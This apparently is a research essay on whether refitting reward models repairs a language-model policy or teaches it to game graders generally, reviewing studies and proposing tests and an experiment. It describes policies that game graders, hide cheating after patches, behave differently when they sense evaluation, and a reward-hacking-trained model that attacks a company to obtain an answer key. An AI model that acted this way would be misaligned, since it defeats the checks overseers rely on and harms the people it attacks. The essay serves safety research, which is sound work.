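Across all 32 historical environments, the policy rediscovered the loopholes that 61% of the real amendments addressed. The same model, given a growing list of rules but no weight updates, found 43%. So training made the policy better at finding loopholes the rules missed, beyond the effect of having the rules in its prompt.

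Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. The highest scores mostly came early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later strategies reused an earlier trick, reworded to sound as if it complied with the new rule. The researchers attribute this to rules that banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

Skill at finding loopholes also transferred to unfamiliar regulations. Policies trained only on the historical regulations found more loopholes in invented ones than policies trained directly on the invented ones did, and the best checkpoint led by more than 15 percentage points.

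This is the strongest evidence in this group for general gaming, since the policy became better at finding flaws in rules it had never seen. It is weaker evidence that the corrections caused the improvement, because Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the same regulations without adding rules. The transfer could have come from any practice at scoring well under regulations. The 15-point figure also comes from the best of several checkpoints.

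The set-up made learning to search for loopholes easier than ordinary refitting would. The policy could read each new rule, while a chatbot cannot read its reward model. The policy also earned more for a strategy that beat the best score so far, which rewarded finding something new. A different language model judged whether two loopholes were the same, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test cases.

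### Can a small correction change the whole policy?

A small correction might have a large effect. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that a tiny change in reward can make the best policy jump to a quite different kind of behaviour.

The argument starts with a reassuring result. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the total reward that a policy can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts as well as possible under reward function $R$. For two reward functions,

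$$\max_{s,a} |Q^*_{R_1} - Q^*_{R_2}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a} |R_1 - R_2|$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and no reward changes by more than 0.01, no action's value changes by more than 0.1. Small changes in reward therefore cause only limited changes in how much each action is worth.

A small penalty can still change the best action completely. Suppose an honest answer earns 6 points, while open cheating and concealed cheating both earn 8, so the best policy can use either kind of cheating. If developers penalise open cheating by 0.1 points, the best policy is to conceal the cheating every time. To make honesty the best policy, they would have to penalise each kind of cheating by more than 2 points.

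Xu proves that an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping answers varied, removes the jump. With a bonus of strength $\alpha$, the probability of choosing the better of two answers is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\alpha}}$$

where $\delta$ is its lead in reward. A lead of 0.1 points moves this from 50% to 73% if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but to more than 99.99% if $\alpha$ is 0.01. A larger bonus makes the change smoother, at the cost of making the policy choose worse answers more often.

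The mathematics is sound, but Xu's examples from language models support it unevenly. The best match is a model that cheated under a weak reward and began hiding its cheating after researchers patched the reward. Both kinds of cheating could pass the original grader, so they may have been nearly tied, as the theory requires. However, a large penalty on open cheating would have had the same effect. The example illustrates how a policy can move to a neighbouring exploit, but it doesn't show that a small correction is enough to cause this.

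Another of Xu's examples is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which people approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Xu interprets this as a jump from truthful answers to persuasive ones. But the study compared one policy before and after training, not two policies trained on slightly different rewards. Missing passages in the reading task are also a simpler explanation for much of the effect. Xu also cites perturbation experiments with several rewards, which are a more suitable test because the researcher controls how much the reward changes.

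The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may reach slowly or never reach. Lyu and colleagues' policies could not adopt an exploit they never generated, however well it would have scored. A tie between two exploits therefore shows where a correction might push the policy, but not whether the policy will get there. A policy can also move from one exploit to another without having learned anything about its grader.

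### Comparing the corrections

The experiments differ too much for a single estimate of how far corrections spread, but their results can be compared:

| Study | Correction | What happened outside the correction | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training against sycophancy | Reward editing fell but did not stop | Repair or general gaming |
| *Countdown-Code* | Penalty for cheating on the training tasks | Cheating on two other benchmarks fell by more than half | Repair |
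| Jose and Stastny | Exploits removed before training | Other misbehaviour stayed low | Prevention, not repair |
| Beigi and colleagues | Auditor trained on sycophancy | Answer length fell sharply, code gaming fell a little | A better grader |
| Baldo and colleagues | Penalties for other habits | "Okay" kept spreading until it had its own penalty | Separate habits or general gaming |
| Lyu and colleagues | Blocking the leading exploit | Another exploit took over, starting 10 or 20 steps later than the original had without the block | Separate habits or general gaming |
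| Liu and colleagues | A new rule after each exploit | New loopholes kept appearing, and the skill transferred | General gaming |

The corrections that generalised most were broad. In *Countdown-Code*, the penalty applied to any cheating on the training tasks, so the policy could not avoid it by switching to another exploit. Baldo and colleagues' penalties, Lyu and colleagues' blocks and most of Liu and colleagues' rules each covered a particular pattern, and the policy found other exploits or kept using them. Denison and colleagues' retraining was also narrow, but it reversed the behaviour that the model's later cheating had built on.

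These experiments differ in more than breadth, so breadth may not be the cause. If it is, the effect of a refit should depend on what labellers compare. Pairs in which labellers prefer honest work to many kinds of trick would cover more of the other tricks a policy could turn to than pairs about padding alone, provided the labellers can recognise the tricks.

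## What evidence would distinguish general gaming from repair?

Suppose a developer has refitted a reward model nine times, and the policy now scores well and no longer pads, flatters or does anything else labellers have complained about. Repair would produce these results, but so would general gaming if the latest grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues make this point about reward-seeking models, which behave identically to aligned models wherever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

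Evidence can favour one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If the developer thinks repair is three times as likely as gaming, and then sees a million answers that a repaired policy and a gaming policy would both have given, the developer should still think repair is three times as likely.

A gaming policy and a repaired policy differ only where the grader is wrong. Suppose the reward model misjudges the answers to 2% of prompts, and the gaming policy exploits half of these mistakes. Its answers then differ from the repaired policy's on 1% of prompts, and it scores higher on those. Its overall training score is therefore slightly higher, and the developer could easily mistake the difference for progress.

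More varied training does not necessarily help. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in some training levels would penalise that habit. But it would not penalise a policy that tracks its grader, because that policy would collect the coin wherever it was to get the reward.

A useful test has to separate what the grader rewards from what the developer intended. It should also distinguish general gaming from a series of exploits that are each specific to one grader, since either can produce a policy that scores well but gives poor answers.

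### Six tests

| Test | Repair | Succession of specific exploits | General gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new grader has a planted flaw of an unseen kind | Ignores the flaw, even after reading about it | Finds the flaw only through training, no faster than a policy without refits | Exploits the flaw at once if it can read about it |
| Time to the first exploit after each refit | Grows, or no exploit appears | Depends on which exploits the policy already writes and the grader accepts | Shrinks by more than those rates explain |
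| Developers restore an old, flawed grader | The old exploit stays away at first | The old exploit returns gradually | The old exploit returns at once if the policy recognises the grader |
| Developers change the policy's beliefs about the grader | Does what the developers want | No consistent change | Does what it believes the grader rewards |
| Developers remove cues about grading | No change | No change, unless a cue triggers the habit | Loses reward, or falls back on tricks that work on most graders |
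| Nothing is graded | Intended behaviour | Old habits continue | May look like repair |

The last column describes a policy that tracks its grader. A policy that exploits a shared error would look more like it had one fixed habit. We could identify this kind of gaming if the habit kept earning reward after every refit while an outside check found the answers wrong.

### Changing the grader

To plant the flaw, developers could build a reward model that adds two points to any answer ending with a proverb, provided no earlier grader had rewarded anything similar. A policy can't exploit this flaw until it has information about it, so the test needs two versions. In one, the prompt describes the flaw and adds that users don't want proverbs, because a repaired policy might otherwise reasonably treat the description as a request. In the other, the policy has to discover the flaw through training.

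Marks and colleagues have come closest to running the first version. Their deliberately trained model also exploited biases they introduced only at test time, so this kind of test can detect general gaming when it exists.

Lyu and colleagues provide a baseline for the time to the first exploit, using policies that had not been through any refits. In their main runs, each exploit that took off had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. If an exploit needs 400 rewards, this takes about 133 steps at a steady three rewards per step, and about 33 steps at twelve. A policy with many leftover tricks could therefore exploit a new grader four times as fast without having learned anything about graders. A fall in the number of rewards needed, for instance from 400 to 200 and then 100 over successive refits, would be stronger evidence of general gaming.

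Counting rewards also predicts onset more reliably than counting steps. In the runs that started with two exploits, onset came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, even without refits. The winning exploits had been rewarded 378 to 670 times by then, well within the earlier range.

Lyu and colleagues measure onset as a rise from the policy's first evaluation under a judge. After a refit, this measure could miss a policy that reads about the new grader and exploits it from the first answer. The baseline should instead be the policy's behaviour just before the refit.

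Restoring an old grader tests whether a correction removed an exploit or only suppressed it. Li and colleagues' idealised formula gives a rough estimate of how long an ordinary habit would take to return. In the earlier example, the first exploit gained 2 points on the honest answer at every update under grader 1 and lost 3 under grader 2. If developers restored grader 1 after equally long stages under both, the exploit would need half a stage to regain its original odds. A much faster return would suggest that the policy had kept something the formula leaves out. If the exploit returned before any update, the policy would have to be responding to a sign that the old grader was back. If the grader were hidden from the policy, none of the three explanations would allow an immediate return.

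### Changing beliefs and cues

Højmark and colleagues have already run the belief test and suggest using it as an early warning during training. Developers could repeat it after each refit to check whether the policy becomes more responsive to the grader.

They would also need to check the fine-tuning for side effects. In the test of broken promises, both copies of the early o3 checkpoint kept their promises more often than the original, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare their models' behavior on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning.

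Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a partial precedent for cue removal. Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, making the user's messages more realistic and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model after release. The edits reduced some presentation habits that graders seemed to encourage, and the model's training reward fell. But internal signs that the model was aware of a grader fell only modestly.

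Some of those habits must therefore depend on other features of the prompts. A policy can learn to write in a certain style whenever a prompt looks like a training exercise, regardless of who will grade the response. To distinguish this habit from grader tracking, researchers should replace one cue at a time with irrelevant text of the same length and style.

### Behaviour where nothing is graded

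Good behaviour in an ungraded setting is only weak evidence of repair, though bad behaviour there is evidence against it. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, appears aligned where nothing suggests a grader, but does harmful or deceptive things when it believes they will earn reward.

In simulated versions of recent cyberattacks, Hacker-Opus, a model trained in reward hacking, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get an answer key. According to *training a misaligned reward seeker*, it first confirmed that the key appeared real. The checkpoint without that training never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the post describes the misalignment as very hard to detect with normal behavioural evaluations.

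Developers have had the same difficulty outside deliberate experiments. Anthropic acknowledged, in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A general check of conduct may miss a policy that misbehaves only when it can get a particular kind of reward.

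Ungraded tests should include tasks where honest work is difficult and a shortcut would score well if the result were graded. Even then, a policy that always acts as though it were in training could pass.

### Probes for grader representations

To detect Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders, Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short descriptions. The researchers sampled 50 of Fable 5's output tokens from each coding episode and had another model judge whether the descriptions mentioned a grader. They separated "nominal" awareness, where the model only represents that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, where it reasons about how the grader will interpret its actions.

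Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in environments that Anthropic had classified as high risk for grader exploitation. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness during training.

These descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked them with a simpler probe. They recorded the model's activations for a phrase about an assistant writing code, then for the same phrase with a mention of training and grading added. The difference between the two is a direction that should correspond to grader awareness. In the high-risk environments, episodes the first method flagged also scored higher on this probe. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, did not find grader awareness.

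A probe can show only that the model represents its grader. To see what that representation affects, Anthropic pushed the activations away from the grader direction in the steering experiment described earlier. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for conduct fell most when the direction specifically represented a style that exploits a model acting as judge.

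Steering the policy's representation of the grader could help tell the three outcomes apart after a series of refits. A policy that relies on habits should lose little reward, because it doesn't use that representation. A repaired policy may represent the grader but shouldn't need to in order to do the task. A policy that tracks its grader should lose much more reward than either. Probe readings alone would separate repair from tracking less well, because both policies could represent the grader.

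Anthropic's experiment is not yet strong evidence of general gaming. The changes were mostly superficial, and the researchers used a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways. They describe steering the model towards grader awareness as a direct test of whether awareness encourages exploitation, but they did not run that test.

The method may also work differently in other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes steering four models on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and measuring how often they mentioned being evaluated. The effect varied widely between models, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strong settings. Empty answers earn no reward either, so researchers have to check that a fall in reward does not just come from damage to the model.

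### Which tests still lack results

Some of the studies described so far tested new flaws, changed beliefs or edited cues, but none provides the results to fill a row of the table for policies with different numbers of refits.

There is even less evidence about how long a policy takes to exploit each successive refit, or what happens when an earlier grader is brought back on its own. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues tested either one. Wolf and colleagues also did not compare refits with a single reward model trained from the start on all the data the refits would have collected.

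### An experiment that varies the refits

That last comparison is the most important, because refitting changes two things together. It gives the reward model better data, and it takes the policy through a series of graders. An experiment with three arms could separate them:

| Arm | Comparisons for the reward model | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20,000, all on the starting policy's answers | One reward model throughout |
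| Refitted | 2,000 before each of ten stages, on the latest policy's answers | A new reward model at each stage, trained on all the labels so far |
| Pooled | The same 20,000 as a partner run in the refitted arm | One reward model throughout |

Every policy trains for 5,000 steps, split into ten stages of 500 in the refitted arm. By the last stage, a refitted policy's reward model has been trained on exactly the same labels as its partner policy's reward model. If the two policies then treat new graders differently, the cause must lie in the earlier stages. The fixed arm shows the effect of the same amount of training when the grader is never corrected.

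The refitted arm must keep training the same policy from stage to stage, since a restart would erase whatever the policy had learned about graders. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies lost variety and got stuck, so a pilot should find a stage length at which exploits become common but the policy still writes other answers. A bonus for variety would also help, provided all three arms get it.

The model also has to be able to reason about graders, so one as small as Wolf and colleagues' would probably be unsuitable. The open model gpt-oss-120b would be a better choice, since training it to cheat made it much more responsive to graders.

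The tasks should have answers that a program can check, so that researchers know the true quality without relying on any of the reward models. Each arm then runs under four conditions:

- Labels are either sound or biased. The biased labels prefer the more confident answer in a fifth of the comparisons, whichever answer is better, and do so at every refit. This creates a shared error whose size the researchers know.
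- Information about the grader is either visible or hidden. In the visible condition, the prompt accurately summarises what the current reward model overrates. In the hidden condition, it contains irrelevant text of the same length.

This makes twelve combinations, so eight runs of each would take 96 training runs. A team with less compute could begin with sound labels only, which halves the number to 48.

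Afterwards, researchers run the six tests on copies of each policy, so that one test cannot affect the next. They should also test a model deliberately trained to game graders, as Marks and colleagues did. If the tests cannot identify that model, a negative result for the other policies would be weak evidence that they had not learned to game graders.

### What would count for and against the argument

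If repeated refitting teaches general gaming, refitted policies should exploit the planted flaw more than both fixed and pooled policies do, and their behaviour should change more when their beliefs about the grader change. Exceeding only one of the other arms would not be enough. Pooled policies get less practice at exploitation because their reward model already penalises the tricks found in the partner run, while fixed policies get plenty of practice but no corrections.

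The advantage should be larger when information about the grader is visible, and larger with sound labels than with biased ones, because a shared error leaves less to gain from adapting. If repetition matters, the effect should grow with the number of refits. Researchers can check this by testing copies of the policy saved after the third, sixth and ninth refits.

If refitted and pooled policies treated the planted flaw alike, any effect of refitting would come from the better labels rather than the succession of graders. If fixed policies exploited the flaw just as readily as refitted ones, long training or practice at exploitation would be enough to explain the behavior. If refitted policies exploited only flaws resembling earlier ones, that would be consistent with their having learned a series of specific exploits rather than general gaming. The best evidence for repair would be refitted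 policies that read about a profitable flaw, could exploit it if asked, and still did the task properly.

A negative result would be informative only if, in most stages, an exploit became common and the next reward model penalised it. Otherwise, the refitted policy would not have had the experience that is supposed to teach it general gaming.

Because the refitted policy is trained against ten different reward models, a positive result might be due more to their variety than to the order of corrections. A further arm could use the same ten reward models but draw one at random for each batch. If those policies gamed new graders equally often, developers could not blame the order of corrections.

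### Why the training run is the unit of replication

A single training run can produce millions of answers, but they all share the same training history. If the policy happens to learn a general trick in its second stage, the trick may affect everything it writes afterwards. Sampling more answers from that policy gives a better estimate of its behavior, but little evidence about what another run would have produced.

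With $R$ runs in an arm and $m$ test answers from each, the standard error of the arm's average gaming rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{R\,m}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the true gaming rate varies between runs, and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ measures how much single answers vary within a run. Suppose these are 10 and 50 percentage points. Two runs with 1,000 answers each give a standard error of about 7.2 points, and increasing to 100,000 answers each only reduces it to 7.1. Eight runs with 1,000 answers each reduce it to 3.6. An analyst who treated the 2,000 answers from the first two runs as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small.

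Each replication has to repeat the whole series, including the labels and the reward models, because runs that share a reward model may all encounter the same unusual flaw. Lyu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole runs to calculate confidence intervals. They also checked their main result by starting policy, because several runs had begun from the same one.

In the proposed experiment, each refitted run has a pooled partner with the same labels, so the analysis should use the difference within each pair. If the two runs in a pair vary independently by the amounts above, eight pairs could reliably detect only large effects, because a measured difference would have to exceed about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

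### Confounds

A policy may exploit a new flaw more often because it has become more capable. Training all policies for the same number of steps helps control for this, but one group could still learn faster than another. Researchers can also compare how often each policy exploits the planted flaw when asked to and when not asked. Suppose refitted policies exploit it 90% of the time when asked and 60% when not, while pooled policies do so 45% and 30% of the time. In both groups, the unasked rate is two-thirds of the asked rate, so the difference in their unasked rates could come entirely from ability.

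A policy can seem to game graders in general when it is only exploiting an error they share. If the labels favor confident answers, a policy that always sounds confident may score well on every reward model trained on them. The test grader should therefore lack this bias and have a new flaw. A policy that depends on the shared error would lose reward under this grader, while one that adapts to its grader, and can read about the change, would drop the confident tone and exploit the new flaw.

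Awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. A policy might ignore a planted flaw because it suspects a trap, and refitted policies could be more suspicious than the others after seeing many exploits stop working. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with activation probes, natural language autoencoders and direct questions to the model, which agreed only weakly. Scenarios based on real coding sessions raised the least suspicion, so ordinary tasks are the best place to plant a flaw. But two of the three measures could still distinguish those scenarios from actual use.

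Researchers can also suppress the model's representations of being evaluated and repeat the tests. When Anthropic did this, several kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. If the difference between refitted and pooled policies changes a lot under this suppression, suspicion of being tested probably explains part of the original result.

Written reasoning is an unreliable substitute for these tests. Anthropic's monitor of written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than its natural language autoencoder did. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The main outcomes should therefore be the policy's actions, such as using the planted flaw or changing its answers when its beliefs change. Its written reasoning can help explain those results, but a policy should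 not be considered repaired just because that reasoning doesn't mention graders.

Leftover habits could also look like general gaming if an old trick works on the new grader. Researchers can check for this by using the new grader to score answers that the policy wrote before the change. If those answers already exploit the planted flaw, the researchers need to choose a different flaw. They should sample many answers, because rare habits can still spread. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems, which was enough to find every exploit that could win.
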